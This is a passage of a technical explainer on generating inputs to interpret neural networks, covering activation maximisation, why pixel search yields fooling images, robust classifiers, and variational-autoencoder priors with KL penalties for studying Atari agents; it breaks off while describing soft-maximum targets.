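# Keeping synthesised inputs realistic when explaining neural networks: variational autoencoder priors and perceptual losses

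## Explaining a network by generating inputs for it

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Training sets the weights so that the network produces suitable outputs, such as the right label for a photograph or a sensible move for a screen of a video game. Reading a trained network's weights reveals almost nothing about what the network responds to, so researchers in the field of interpretability use less direct methods. One is to build an input that makes the network do something specific, such as fire a chosen neuron or brake a simulated car, and then look at that input.

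*Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019), a survey of these methods, traces the idea to neuroscience experiments in the 1950s, in which Hubel and Wiesel showed images to a cat while recording from its visual cortex. One cell fired strongly for a bar of light at certain positions and angles. Neuroscientists call such an image the cell's preferred stimulus. Hubel and Wiesel had to try one image after another until a cell fired, but for an artificial network, a computer can calculate exactly how a small change to each pixel would alter a neuron's response.

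### Activation maximisation

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, turned this into a procedure and named it activation maximisation. Take the network to be explained, the target network, and hold its weights $\theta$ fixed. Write $h(\theta, x)$ for the activation of one neuron when the input is $x$. The task is to find the input that makes this activation as large as possible:

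$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; h(\theta, x)$$

For a deep network nobody can solve this exactly, since $h$ may have many separate peaks, but it is easy to climb towards one of them. Start from an image $x_0$ of random pixels. Compute the gradient of the activation with respect to the image, which has one entry per pixel and gives the rate at which the activation would rise if that pixel became brighter. Add a small multiple of the gradient to the image, and repeat:

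$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon \, \frac{\partial h(\theta, x_t)}{\partial x_t}$$

The step size $\epsilon$ is chosen by trial and error. The climb ends when the activation stops rising or passes some threshold, or after a set number of steps. Training a network also uses gradients computed by backpropagation, but it keeps the data fixed and changes the weights.

In the simplest case, the neuron computes a weighted sum of the pixels, $h = w \cdot x$. The gradient is then $w$ everywhere, so every step adds a small multiple of $w$ to the image, which comes to look like the neuron's weights but also grows brighter without limit. Erhan and colleagues prevented this growth by fixing the image's norm, $\lVert x \rVert = \rho$, which for the weighted sum gives $x^* = \rho\, w / \lVert w \rVert$. In their experiments, on small networks trained on handwritten digits and on patches of natural images, they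 rescaled the image after every step to the average norm of a real one. They ran gradient ascent from nine random starting points per neuron and were surprised to find that most of the runs ended at roughly the same pattern.

The rule has hardly changed since. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) state it in the same form in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* and run a variant of it for 1,000 steps on three standard convolutional image classifiers and a vision transformer with about 86 million weights.

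The method is not limited to single neurons. The search can raise or lower any quantity that can be computed from the network's output and differentiated, and this quantity is called the target function. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) point out that the easiest way to raise the *probability* of one class is often to suppress the evidence for all the others. They got better pictures by maximising the raw score that the classifier computes before it converts scores to probabilities. However, Nguyen and colleagues note in their survey that an image that maximises the raw score for "hartebeest" is likely to score highly for "impala" too, since the two antelopes look alike, so it may fail to show what is peculiar to the hartebeest output.

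A bigger problem is that unconstrained optimisation over pixels usually produces a fooling image, an unrecognisable pattern to which the network still responds strongly. Much of the later research has focused on preventing this.

### Why not look through the data?

An alternative is to run a large collection of real images through the network and keep the ones that activate the neuron most. Researchers do this very often, frequently keeping the top nine, and a major advantage is that every image is real. Erhan and colleagues had already noted that someone must decide how many images to keep, work out what they have in common, and guess which part of each one the neuron responds to.

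*Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a neuron that fires for a photograph of a lawn mower on grass. The neuron might be responding to the mower or to the grass, and more photographs may not settle which, because the two tend to appear together. In a search that starts from noise, grass should appear only if adding it raises the activation. The image synthesised for the lawn mower output contained grass, which gave the researchers some reason to think that the network used the grass as evidence.

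In a more striking example from the survey, researchers searched for images that would make a captioning network output "A bird is sitting on a branch", and got branches and trees without any birds. To check whether this was a quirk of the search, they took a real photograph of a bird on a branch and erased the bird with Photoshop. The network's caption still included a bird. Synthesis had separated birds from branches, which the training photographs had nearly always shown together.

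Synthesis can also produce cases that a dataset lacks, which matters most when the interesting cases are rare or dangerous. Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019) give the example of a self-driving car in *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2020. Testing the car on a fixed set of scenes requires someone to think of every potential failure beforehand. Rupprecht et al. consider it nearly impossible to list every interaction with drivers, pedestrians, cyclists and weather, even in simulation. A search could find a failure that nobody had thought to include.

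A third advantage is that synthesis can work without a dataset, which helps when someone else trained the network and has not shared the data. The basic procedure uses only the network. Simple hand-designed constraints, such as a penalty on sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, also need no data, and they already make the pictures much easier to recognise. But the versions that produce the most realistic pictures rely on a second network trained on images. These need not be the images used to train the target network. Nguyen and colleagues reused a model trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, to explain a network trained on a separate collection of places, and it worked well. For a game-playing agent, getting images is hardly a problem, because one can record as many frames as needed by letting the agent play.

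Real images still have the advantage of variety. A search tends to return a single extreme example, whereas a dataset contains inputs that excite the neuron strongly, moderately and barely at all. Olah and colleagues describe a neuron whose synthesised image seemed to show the tops of dogs' heads, including the eyes. When they forced the search to produce several different images, some had no eyes, and the common element seemed to be the texture of fur. Images from the dataset, including one of a spoon whose colour and texture resembled a dog's coat, broadly supported this, and the two sources together were more convincing than either would have been alone.

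### Saliency maps and counterfactuals

Generating an input from scratch is a way to answer a general question, such as what sort of scene makes a particular car brake. Two other kinds of explanation start from an existing input.

A saliency map is a heat map over a given input that marks the parts the network's output depends on most. The simplest version computes the gradient from the update rule above once, at the given image, and displays its size at each pixel. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) presented this technique alongside images generated from scratch for whole classes. Other versions cover part of the image with a grey patch and record how far the output falls. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2017) used saliency maps to find out what strong Atari-playing agents attend to and whether they make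 their decisions for the right reasons. Given an image of a street where the car brakes, a saliency map might highlight the pedestrian, but it cannot show a street that nobody has supplied. Rupprecht and colleagues stress this difference between saliency maps and their own method.

A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of a given input on which the network decides differently. If a self-driving car brakes in a street scene but drives on when only the pedestrian is erased, this suggests that the pedestrian was the reason for braking. The change has to be small, because otherwise too many differences could account for the new decision. It also has to make sense to a person. Following the gradient from a real photograph easily produces an adversarial example, an input changed so slightly that a person may not notice, though the network's output changes completely. The survey by Nguyen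 and colleagues mentions a picture of a school bus that a network relabels "ostrich" after such a change. This is formally a different decision on a nearby input, but it does not help a person understand why the network recognised a bus.

### States, actions and Q-values

The most important networks below are agents trained by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and error with a numerical reward. In the Atari game Seaquest, for example, the player steers a submarine, earns points by shooting enemies, and has to surface before the oxygen runs out. One frame might show the submarine deep under water, with an enemy approaching from the left and the oxygen meter nearly empty.

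That frame is the state, $s$. In Rupprecht and colleagues' experiments, the agent receives it as a greyscale image of 84 by 84 pixels. The agent's actions, $a$, are the moves it can make, such as up, left or fire. Its policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability that it picks each action in each state. After every action, the game moves to a new state and may give the agent a reward, here in points.

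A good player thinks about more than the next point, and so many agents estimate Q-values. The Q-value of an action in a given state is the total future reward that the agent can expect if it takes that action now and then follows its policy, with later rewards counting for less:

$$Q(s, a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r_t + \gamma\, r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots \;\middle|\; s_t = s,\; a_t = a \,\right]$$

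The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. Rupprecht and colleagues used 0.95 for their Atari agents, so a point earned twenty steps later is worth about 0.36 of a point earned now. A deep Q-network, or DQN, takes in the frame and outputs one Q-value for each action. *Learn to Interpret Atari Agents* (2018) explains that if those values are right, the best policy is to take the action with the highest one. In the imagined frame, a competent agent should assign a much higher value to "up" than to any other action, since all the others risk suffocation.

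Q-values make convenient target functions. One can search for a frame that maximises the Q-value of "left", or for one in which even the best action has a low Q-value, meaning that the agent predicts a poor return whatever it does.

### Staying close to real inputs

An 84 by 84 image with 256 shades of grey can take about $10^{17{,}000}$ different forms, and nearly all of them look like the static on an untuned television. The game Seaquest can produce only a tiny fraction of them, because a short list of quantities determines everything on the screen: the positions of the submarine and the enemies, the remaining oxygen and the score. The data manifold is the small, roughly low-dimensional part of input space where real inputs lie, and inputs away from it are called off-manifold. Nobody could write out the list of quantities for photographs of the world, but the working assumption is that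 they also lie on such a manifold.

A generator is a network that turns a short vector, the latent code, into a full-sized input. Rupprecht and colleagues use codes of 100 numbers for frames of 7,056 pixels; the generator of Nguyen and colleagues in 2016 took 4,096 numbers and drew a colour photograph. If $g$ is the generator and $z$ the code, the search can move through codes and leave the pixels to the generator:

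$$z_{t+1} = z_t + \epsilon \, \frac{\partial h(\theta, g(z_t))}{\partial z_t}$$

Both networks stay fixed, and only the code changes. A single step can shift a whole object, such as a submarine, whereas a step in pixel space would adjust thousands of separate pixels. The search can also return only images that the generator can produce. The generator and the distribution researchers assume over its codes together form the prior, which is what they assume about inputs before consulting the target network.

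A good prior makes generated inputs look better, but a plausible input can still give an unfaithful explanation. Plausibility is how closely a generated input resembles real data, and faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the target network computes. In the lawn mower example, a generator trained on photographs in which lawn mowers always stood on grass may paint grass under every lawn mower, whether or not the grass affects the neuron. If it has no effect, the picture would still be plausible, but it would wrongly suggest that the neuron responds to grass. Static that drives the same neuron to its maximum resembles no real data, yet it does show something the network responds to. Olah and colleagues concede that learned priors give the most photorealistic results but leave it unclear what came from the network and what came from the prior.

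A variational autoencoder (VAE) is a generator trained together with an encoder that maps inputs to codes. Rupprecht and colleagues train one on 10,000 frames recorded while the agent acts, using losses meant to preserve the details that affect the agent's decisions. They then search the VAE's latent space for states that meet a chosen target, such as a road scene in which the agent strongly favours braking.

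## Why free search over pixels produces noise

The fooling images that free search produces often look like coloured static. *Deep Neural Networks Are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2015) made these images widely known and reported that classifiers label them with high confidence. Rupprecht and colleagues cite it for the warning that a search from random noise is far too loosely constrained. This explains why the search can end in static, but not why gradient ascent reaches static before it reaches an image of a submarine or a bird.

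### Many small changes add up

Consider again a neuron that computes a weighted sum of the pixels. An Atari frame of 84 by 84 has 7,056 of them, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white). Suppose that the weights have an average size of 0.1, ignoring their signs. Now brighten every pixel that has a positive weight by 0.01, and darken every pixel that has a negative weight by the same amount. The score rises by

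$$\sum_i |w_i| \times 0.01 = 7{,}056 \times 0.1 \times 0.01 \approx 7.$$

A change of 0.01 is two or three of the 256 shades of grey, which most people would not notice.

Adding an object raises the score much less than the invisible speckle does. If an enemy submarine covers 50 pixels and changes each by 0.5, the score rises by at most about $50 \times 0.1 \times 0.5 = 2.5$, and it rises that much only if all 50 weights have the right sign.

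The speckle has a large effect only when the pixel changes align with the weights. If each pixel moved up or down by 0.01 at random, most of the effects would cancel, and the score would typically change by only about $0.01 \times 0.1 \times \sqrt{7{,}056} \approx 0.08$ (taking every weight to be 0.1 in size). Aligned changes of the same size have 84 times the effect. A network can therefore cope well with ordinary camera noise and still fail badly against a search that uses its gradient, which gives the right direction for every pixel at once.

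Close to any given image, a deep network behaves roughly like a weighted sum, with the gradient in place of the weights. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, credit this explanation of adversarial examples to Goodfellow and colleagues (2015) and list several competing explanations.

Near a real image, there are many ways to change a classifier's output without visibly changing the picture. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs in ten classes. For each of 100 test images, they looked for the smallest change that made a classifier give a different answer, then the smallest such change at right angles to the first, and so on for 50 directions, each at right angles to all the earlier ones. The required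 distance grew slowly and smoothly. With an ordinarily trained classifier, the changes were still hard to see at the fiftieth direction, and mixtures of the 50 directions mostly changed the answer at similar distances.

### Directions that training never touched

This arithmetic doesn't explain why the result looks like static. It would also hold if the weights formed a clear picture of a submarine, and the search would then produce a submarine. Part of the reason is what training does to the weights, which an example in three dimensions is enough to show.

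Suppose that every input has three numbers, but in all the training data the third is zero, so the data lie on a flat plane. A neuron computes $h = w \cdot x$. When gradient descent reduces the training loss $L$ with a learning rate $\eta$, it changes the weights by

$$\Delta w = -\eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial h} \, x.$$

The third entry of $x$ is always zero, so training never changes the third weight. If the neuron starts with the random weights $(0.2, -0.1, 0.5)$, training might take it to $(1.2, 0.4, 0.5)$. On real data the leftover 0.5 is always multiplied by zero, so it doesn't affect the output and no test on real data can detect it.

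The gradient with respect to the *input*, however, is all of $w$, including the leftover. Suppose a search starts at the real input $(1, 1, 0)$, where the score is 1.6, and adds twice the gradient. It arrives at $(3.4, 1.8, 1.0)$, where the score is 5.3. This point is off the plane, and leaving the plane contributed to the higher score.

In three dimensions, the leftover is a small part of the gradient. But if Atari frames varied along only 100 of their 7,056 directions, a neuron connected to every pixel would keep its random starting values in the other 6,956, and these would look like noise when displayed as an image.

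Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, made this into a theorem. Their network has $d$ inputs and one hidden layer of $m$ neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum and outputs zero if the sum is negative (this is what "ReLU" means). The training data leave $\ell$ of the $d$ directions unused. Take any input on the data subspace, and let $k$ be the number of neurons that are active there. Then the part of the gradient that points straight off the subspace has a length of at least

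$$\sqrt{\frac{k\,\ell}{2\,m\,d}}$$

with a probability of at least $1 - e^{-\ell/16}$ over the random starting weights. With the Atari numbers above and half the neurons active, the bound is about 0.5. If the slope stayed that steep, moving the image by a distance of 10 would be enough to cancel an output of 5, while an image whose pixel values are around 1 in size has a length of about 84.

A steep slope might level off, so Melamed and colleagues also constructed a perturbation that provably flips the network's answer. They add up the leftover weights of the neurons that push the output down and subtract the leftover weights of those that push it up. Random vectors in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular to each other, so each neuron responds mainly to its own contribution. The same direction works for any input on the subspace, and only the distance depends on the input. The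 proof requires many more unused directions than neurons.

Their experiments support the mechanism. They trained three-layer networks on handwritten digits projected onto 32 dimensions, varying the size of the first layer's random starting weights. With smaller starting weights, an attack had to move an image further off the data subspace to change the network's answer, while attacks *within* the subspace worked about as well as before. This is what one would expect if the leftover weights make off-data attacks easy. Penalising large weights (L2 regularisation) has a similar effect, because it shrinks the leftover weights a little at every training step.

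These proofs may not fully carry over to real networks, because they cover only training of the first layer, on data in a perfectly flat subspace. Melamed et al. leave curved manifolds as an open problem. They found that 98 of the 3,072 directions in CIFAR-10 account for 90% of the variation, and 216 account for 95%. The other directions still contain some variation, so in practice training changes the weights along them weakly instead of leaving them unchanged. Neurons in a convolutional network take small patches as input, not whole images, so the argument has to be about how varied the patches are.

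*Credit Assignment via Neural Manifold Noise Correlation* (2026) extends the reasoning to hidden layers, where the learned part of each layer's weights comes from the activations that reached that layer during training. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, sensitivity became increasingly concentrated in the directions that real activations occupy. The gradient of a trained network therefore has a learned part that relates to real inputs and a leftover part that does not, and a free search follows both.

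### How far the search has to travel

Salvatore and colleagues in effect ran activation maximisation on a large scale. They started from random pixels, raised the log-probability of one class by gradient ascent, kept the pixel values within the valid range, and stopped once the classifier was 90% confident. For a standard CIFAR-10 classifier with about 95% accuracy, the resulting images still looked like noise.

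They then asked how many directions these images spread over. Their main measure, the participation ratio, uses the variances $\lambda_j$ of the images along their principal directions:

$$d_{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

This measure equals $n$ if the images vary equally along $n$ directions and not at all along the rest. It was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for the images that the classifier confidently assigned to a class, and about 10 for real photographs of a class.

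The figure of 3,060 needs some care, because the random starting images already spread over every direction. That spread could survive only if the search stopped close to where it began. For the networks with the highest-dimensional sets of confident images, the squared distance between the start and end of the search was close to zero, compared with about 512 between two random images in this space. The search did not have to create an object or any other structure, because static that the classifier labelled a cat lay very close to the static it started from.

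The same thing happened with CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, so the problem is not specific to classifiers with a fixed list of labels. A real image typically gets a similarity score of about 0.3 with a vague caption such as "an image of a cat". Salvatore and colleagues searched for images that scored at least 0.6 and got noise, just as easily as they did for a caption of random letters.

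### Hand-made remedies

The obvious response is to penalise or filter out whatever makes static look like static. Researchers have mostly used four kinds of remedy.

*Total variation* is the sum of the sizes of the differences between neighbouring pixels, and the search is penalised in proportion to it. In the speckle from the linear example, each pixel is shifted by 0.01, with signs that vary as if at random. An 84 by 84 image has 13,944 pairs of neighbours, and about half of them would differ by 0.02, which gives a total of about 140. A square of 10 by 10 pixels, raised by a clearly visible 0.5, differs from its surroundings only along its edge, which gives a total of 20. The penalty is therefore about seven times as large for the invisible speckle, which reverses the advantage it had over visible shapes.

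*Blur* replaces each pixel in the image or the update with an average of its neighbourhood at each step. Averaging 25 pixels reduces unrelated speckles to about a fifth of their strength but leaves the inside of a large uniform region unchanged. So broad patterns accumulate over the steps, while fine ones have to be rebuilt after every blur.

*Jitter* shifts the image by a few random pixels between steps, so a pattern that works only when each speckle sits on the right pixel gains nothing on average. For a weighted sum, averaging over the shifts is the same as blurring the weights. Researchers often add small random rotations, rescaling and crops for the same reason.

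The *frequency-based parametrisation* in Olah and colleagues' *Feature Visualization* stores the image as a sum of waves, from broad to fine, and the search adjusts the strength of each wave. With suitable scaling, broad shapes grow faster than fine grain. Unlike a penalty, this doesn't rule out any image or change which one scores best, but it changes which images the search reaches first. Sobolev gradients have a similar effect because they smooth each update.

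Rupprecht et al. acknowledge that direct search with these remedies works well on image classifiers. But the remedies assume only that neighbouring pixels tend to be similar and that a small shift should not matter much, and a smooth, shapeless blob fully satisfies both assumptions.

### Why agents are harder

Rupprecht and colleagues tried the remedies on a DQN agent that plays Atari games, starting with Sobolev gradients and then using total variation, Gaussian blur, jitter, rotation, scaling and cropping. They report that every version produced a fooling image far from any valid game state. They compared the images by eye and did not measure the difference, but the images they print look nothing like a game. They conclude that common visualisation techniques cannot be applied directly to such agents, because their features are not complex enough to rebuild a meaningful frame.

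That conclusion is too strong. *An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2018) had already reported pixel searches on Atari agents. Most of the images used jitter, and some used total variation and a penalty that sets unhelpful pixels to zero. For Rainbow, a more elaborate relative of DQN, an output neuron in Seaquest produced an image with something like a submarine and the seabed. In Freeway, a game about crossing a busy road, one of Rainbow's inner neurons seemed to capture the lanes. The Q-value outputs of the plain DQN gave nothing interpretable, which agrees with Rupprecht et al. Such and colleagues tuned the penalties by hand for some images, and they present the pictures as examples, not a systematic survey. They suggested a generative model of Atari frames might do better.

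The most thorough attempt used a different game, CoinRun, in which a character runs and jumps past enemies and buzzsaws to reach a coin in randomly generated levels. Researchers trained an agent that failed about one level in 200, then searched for 64 by 64 colour images that would activate its neurons. For neurons beyond the first layer, the search produced featureless clouds of colour.

To fix this, they tried larger and smaller jitter, penalised extreme colours, and changed the target function. They also retrained the agent on randomly generated graphics and on images with added noise, and briefly tried adversarial training (explained below). None of these changes made a noticeable difference to the quality of the pictures.

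The agent did have features that a person could understand. The same researchers recorded a few thousand frames of play, grouped the channels of a hidden layer into a small number of recurring combinations, and looked at the patches of real frames that activated each combination most. Several combinations were easy to name because they responded to coins, buzzsaws, the ends of platforms or the edges of boxes. To check that the agent used such features, the researchers edited its weights to blind it to buzzsaws. The share of levels it lost to buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while its losses to enemies hardly changed. So the clouds of colour came from a failure of the search, not from a lack of understandable features in the network.

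Their explanation is that CoinRun requires very little visual skill. The agent can detect coins without learning much about what they look like, by relying on a shortcut such as a small arrangement of pixels that occurs at coins and nowhere else in the game. The shortcut is reliable on game frames but behaves unpredictably on other images. A classifier trained on ImageNet has fewer such shortcuts because it has to separate a thousand classes of object against many kinds of background. This fits the finding by Such and colleagues that edge detectors in the first layer of Atari agents were never as crisp as those in vision models, perhaps because the games are visually simple.

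The shortcut explanation fits the subspace argument, since a simple game leaves many directions unused. But the subspace argument doesn't easily explain why one of the fixes failed. Adding independent noise to every pixel spreads the training images over all directions, so training should change every weight at least slightly, yet the pictures did not improve. Perhaps the noise was too weak to matter. If it was strong enough, leftover starting weights cannot fully explain the poor pictures, and a detector fully trained to pick out only a few pixels would produce them too.

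### Is the noise meaningful?

Ilyas and colleagues (2019) argued that much of this noise is real information rather than an accident of training that should be removed. In their best-known experiment, they turned photographs into adversarial examples, such as a picture of a dog that a trained network took for a cat. They labelled that picture "cat" and trained a new network on a dataset of such images. Nearly every label looked wrong to a person, but the new network still learned to classify many unaltered photographs correctly.

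The alterations must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in real photographs of cats and help to predict the label. Ilyas et al. call these patterns non-robust features because a tiny change to the image can reverse them. This experiment should have failed if the strict subspace picture were right, because real photographs would then have no component in the unused directions, and a network that learned to rely on those directions would do no better than chance on real photographs. At least some of what looks like noise must therefore lie along directions in which real data vary.

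If this is right, an image that looks like static may be a faithful explanation. If a classifier recognises cats partly by a faint texture that people cannot see, the image that best explains it includes that texture. Blurring the image or penalising its total variation would remove the texture, leaving an image that looks better but shows only the part of the network's behaviour that people already understand.

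Gorton and Lewis (2025) offer an intermediate account in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. Superposition is the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them directions that overlap slightly. If 50 unrelated features each overlap with the "cat" direction by 0.1, raising each of them by a barely noticeable 0.1 raises the apparent evidence for "cat" by 0.5, because the small effects add up as they did with the pixels. An image that exploits this would contain traces of dozens of features unrelated to cats, and would look like noise. In this account, the network did learn each of these features, but their combination is meaningless.

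Gorton and Lewis tested the idea on toy networks that represent 100 features with 20 neurons. The more superposition they induced, the easier the networks generally were to attack, and training against attacks reduced the superposition. For real image classifiers, they measured superposition indirectly, by how accurately a second network could reconstruct the classifier's activations from a few active features. The reconstructions were more accurate for more robust classifiers. They concede that nobody can yet adjust superposition directly in a real network, so they could not test whether changing it there would change robustness.

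These accounts are compatible, and a noisy image probably mixes all three ingredients. Leftover weights depend on the random start and predictive patterns depend on the data, so comparing independently trained networks can help separate the two. Adversarial examples made for one network often fool another trained independently, which suggests that leftover weights are not the only factor. A person cannot tell the ingredients apart by looking at a single noisy image from one network.

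### Robust classifiers

In some cases gradient ascent over raw pixels does produce a recognisable picture, with no generator and no smoothing. It happens with classifiers that have gone through adversarial training. At every step of this training, an algorithm looks for the small change to each image that most damages the classifier's answer, and the classifier then learns from the damaged image. Since these changes usually lead off the data manifold, the training reaches directions that ordinary training neglects. (Some adversarial examples lie on the manifold, and they are a separate problem.)

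Paiton and colleagues found that adversarial training flattened the boundaries between classes and moved them further from real images. Changes that altered the network's answer became visible from about the twentieth direction onwards. The training method mattered considerably more than the architecture or the accuracy. Gorton and Lewis also cite Engstrom and colleagues (2019), who found that the neurons of adversarially trained networks corresponded to concepts people understand.

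Salvatore and colleagues repeated their search from random pixels on 18 CIFAR-10 networks of varying robustness. They measured robustness as the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under a strong attack. The search produced only noise on a network that scored 43%, a recognisable dog and horse on one that scored 60%, and a recognisable horse, dog and deer on one that scored 71%. Even on the 71% network, the images for most of the ten classes were unrecognisable. The recognisable images came from the classes whose confident images spread over the fewest directions. For the most robust network, this was about 80 to 140 directions, still many times more than for real photographs.

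Much of the problem therefore lies in the target network rather than the search. The same gradient ascent, started from the same kind of static, produces a horse with one network and nothing recognisable with another. The finding is of limited use for explanation, however, because adversarial training produces a different network, with different weights and often lower accuracy on ordinary images. Explaining why a particular agent keeps suffocating in Seaquest requires studying that agent as it is. Rupprecht et al. therefore kept the agent unchanged and used a generator to restrict the search.

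## The variational autoencoder and its KL penalty

Even an ordinary autoencoder could restrict the search. Its encoder turns a frame into a latent code, its decoder rebuilds the frame from that code, and training adjusts both until the rebuilt frames resemble the originals. But the decoder is trained only on the codes of real frames, which may lie far apart. If the search moved into the space between them, training would not have constrained what the decoder produces.

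A variational autoencoder reduces this problem in two ways. First, the encoder outputs a Gaussian distribution over codes for each frame instead of a single code, and the decoder must rebuild the frame from random draws. Second, the KL penalty pulls these distributions towards the standard normal distribution, with a mean of 0 and a width (standard deviation) of 1 in every dimension. If this works, a code drawn at random from the standard normal decodes to something like a real frame.

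Rupprecht and colleagues built a fairly small variational autoencoder. In the encoder, four convolutional layers shrink the frame, and a final layer outputs 100 means and 100 log-variances, which determine the widths of the distributions. The decoder has the same layers in reverse. To collect training frames, they let the agent play but made it take a random action 10% of the time. Training took about four hours on one graphics card.

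### The training objective

The objective comes from treating the decoder as a model of how frames arise. First draw a code $z$ from the standard normal distribution $p(z)$, then draw a frame from a distribution $p(s \mid z)$ centred on the decoded image $g(z)$. The probability of a particular frame $s$ is then

$$p(s) = \int p(s \mid z)\, p(z)\, dz.$$

Ideally, training would make this probability as high as possible for every recorded frame. The integral is hard to estimate, though, because almost every random code decodes to an image unlike $s$ and contributes practically nothing. The encoder helps by supplying a distribution $q(z \mid s)$ that concentrates on codes likely to produce $s$. Multiplying and dividing by $q$ turns the integral into an average over draws from $q$. The logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms, so

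$$\log p(s) \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(s \mid z)\big] \;-\; \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid s)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

Training maximises the right-hand side, which is called the evidence lower bound (ELBO). It equals a term for reconstruction accuracy minus the KL penalty. The gap between the two sides is the KL divergence between $q$ and the exact distribution of codes given the frame, so a better encoder gives a tighter bound.

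If $p(s \mid z)$ is a Gaussian with the same spread $\tau$ for every pixel, maximising the bound is the same as minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_q\,\lVert s - g(z)\rVert^2 + 2\tau^2\, \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid s)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

In theory, the weight of the penalty depends on how much pixel error one treats as noise. Rupprecht et al. simply set the weight to $\lambda = 0.0001$ and replace the plain pixel error with losses that take the agent into account.

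Training also needs a gradient through the random draw. The usual trick is to draw a vector $\xi$ of standard normal noise and compute the code as $z = \mu + \sigma \odot \xi$, where $\odot$ multiplies the vectors entry by entry. All the randomness is in $\xi$, so ordinary backpropagation can adjust the means $\mu$ and the widths $\sigma$.

### What the penalty costs

The KL divergence from $q$ to $p$ is the average of $\log q(z) - \log p(z)$ over draws from $q$. In one dimension, with mean $\mu$ and width $\sigma$, the difference of the logarithms is

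$$-\ln \sigma - \frac{(z-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{z^2}{2}.$$

On average $(z-\mu)^2$ equals $\sigma^2$ and $z^2$ equals $\mu^2 + \sigma^2$, which leaves

$$\mathrm{KL} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma^2\right).$$

The unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. With 100 independent dimensions, the total penalty is the sum of 100 such terms.

| Mean | Width | Penalty (nats) |
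|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 4.5 |
| 0 | 2 | 0.8 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 1.8 |
| 0 | 0.01 | 4.1 |

The penalty grows with the square of the mean but only slowly as the width shrinks. Small widths in many dimensions still add up to a large penalty, about 181 nats for a width of 0.1 in all 100 dimensions. The penalty is infinite at a width of exactly zero, which would reduce the distribution to a single code.

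### Searching over means and widths

Rupprecht and colleagues apply the KL penalty again after training, during the search. Their search adjusts a mean and a width for each of the 100 latent dimensions rather than a single code, so its result has the same form as the encoder's output.

It starts from a random vector. To evaluate the current means and widths, the search draws a code $z = \mu + \sigma \odot \xi$ and decodes it into a colour frame. It then converts the frame to greyscale, using a weighted sum of the colour channels so that gradients can pass through, and gives it to the agent. The agent outputs its Q-values, which I will write as $A(s)$ for a frame $s$, and the target function $T$ reduces them to one number. The search minimises an energy:

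$$E(\mu, \sigma) = T\big(A(g(\mu + \sigma \odot \xi))\big) + \alpha\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\mathcal{N}(\mu, \sigma^2)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0, I)\big).$$

Backpropagation runs through the agent and then the decoder to the means and widths, and gradient descent changes only those 200 numbers.

The widths matter because the target has to hold for random draws. Suppose that in one latent dimension the target has its lowest value at a certain code and rises by $\tfrac{1}{2}c\,d^2$ at a distance $d$ from it. A large $c$ means a narrow pit, where a slight change to the code spoils the result. A distribution of width $\sigma$ centred on the pit raises the average target by $\tfrac{1}{2}c\,\sigma^2$. Adding the penalty and minimising over the width gives

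$$\sigma^2 = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha + c}.$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the best width is 0.5 for a gentle pit with $c = 3$ and 0.1 for a steep one with $c = 99$. At these widths, the energy includes an extra term of $\tfrac{\alpha}{2}\ln(1 + c/\alpha)$, which is about 0.7 for the gentle pit and 2.3 for the steep one. If the two are equally far from zero, the steep pit has the lower energy only if it is deeper by more than 1.6. The search therefore favours codes whose neighbours also meet the target over isolated codes that happen to trigger an extreme response. Some nearby codes can still miss the target, because only the average matters.

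This depends on drawing fresh noise at every step, which the preprint does not state explicitly. If the noise stayed fixed, the search could still move towards a single code while leaving every width at 1, which would avoid the penalty for narrow widths entirely.

The trade-off for the means is simpler. If the target falls by 3 for every unit moved in some direction, the energy in that direction is $-3\mu + \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha\mu^2$, which is lowest at $\mu = 3/\alpha$. With $\alpha = 1$, the mean moves 3 units and the KL penalty is 4.5 nats. With $\alpha = 100$, it moves only 0.03 units, and the widths stay close to 1 as well. The result is practically a random draw from the generator, an ordinary frame that shows hardly anything about the agent. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the mean moves 30 units, far beyond any code likely to have occurred in training.

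A suitable $\alpha$ also depends on the scale of the Q-values. If they were ten times larger, the same $\alpha$ would be ten times weaker relative to the target. The preprint gives no value for $\alpha$. According to its supplement, all the Atari games share the same settings, although better ones exist for some games.

### Turning Q-values into targets

Suppose that the agent assigns Q-values of 1 to "left", 4 to "up" and 2 to "fire". To find situations that the agent considers bad, the search should lower the highest of these. Rupprecht and colleagues use a soft maximum, an average in which higher values get exponentially more weight:

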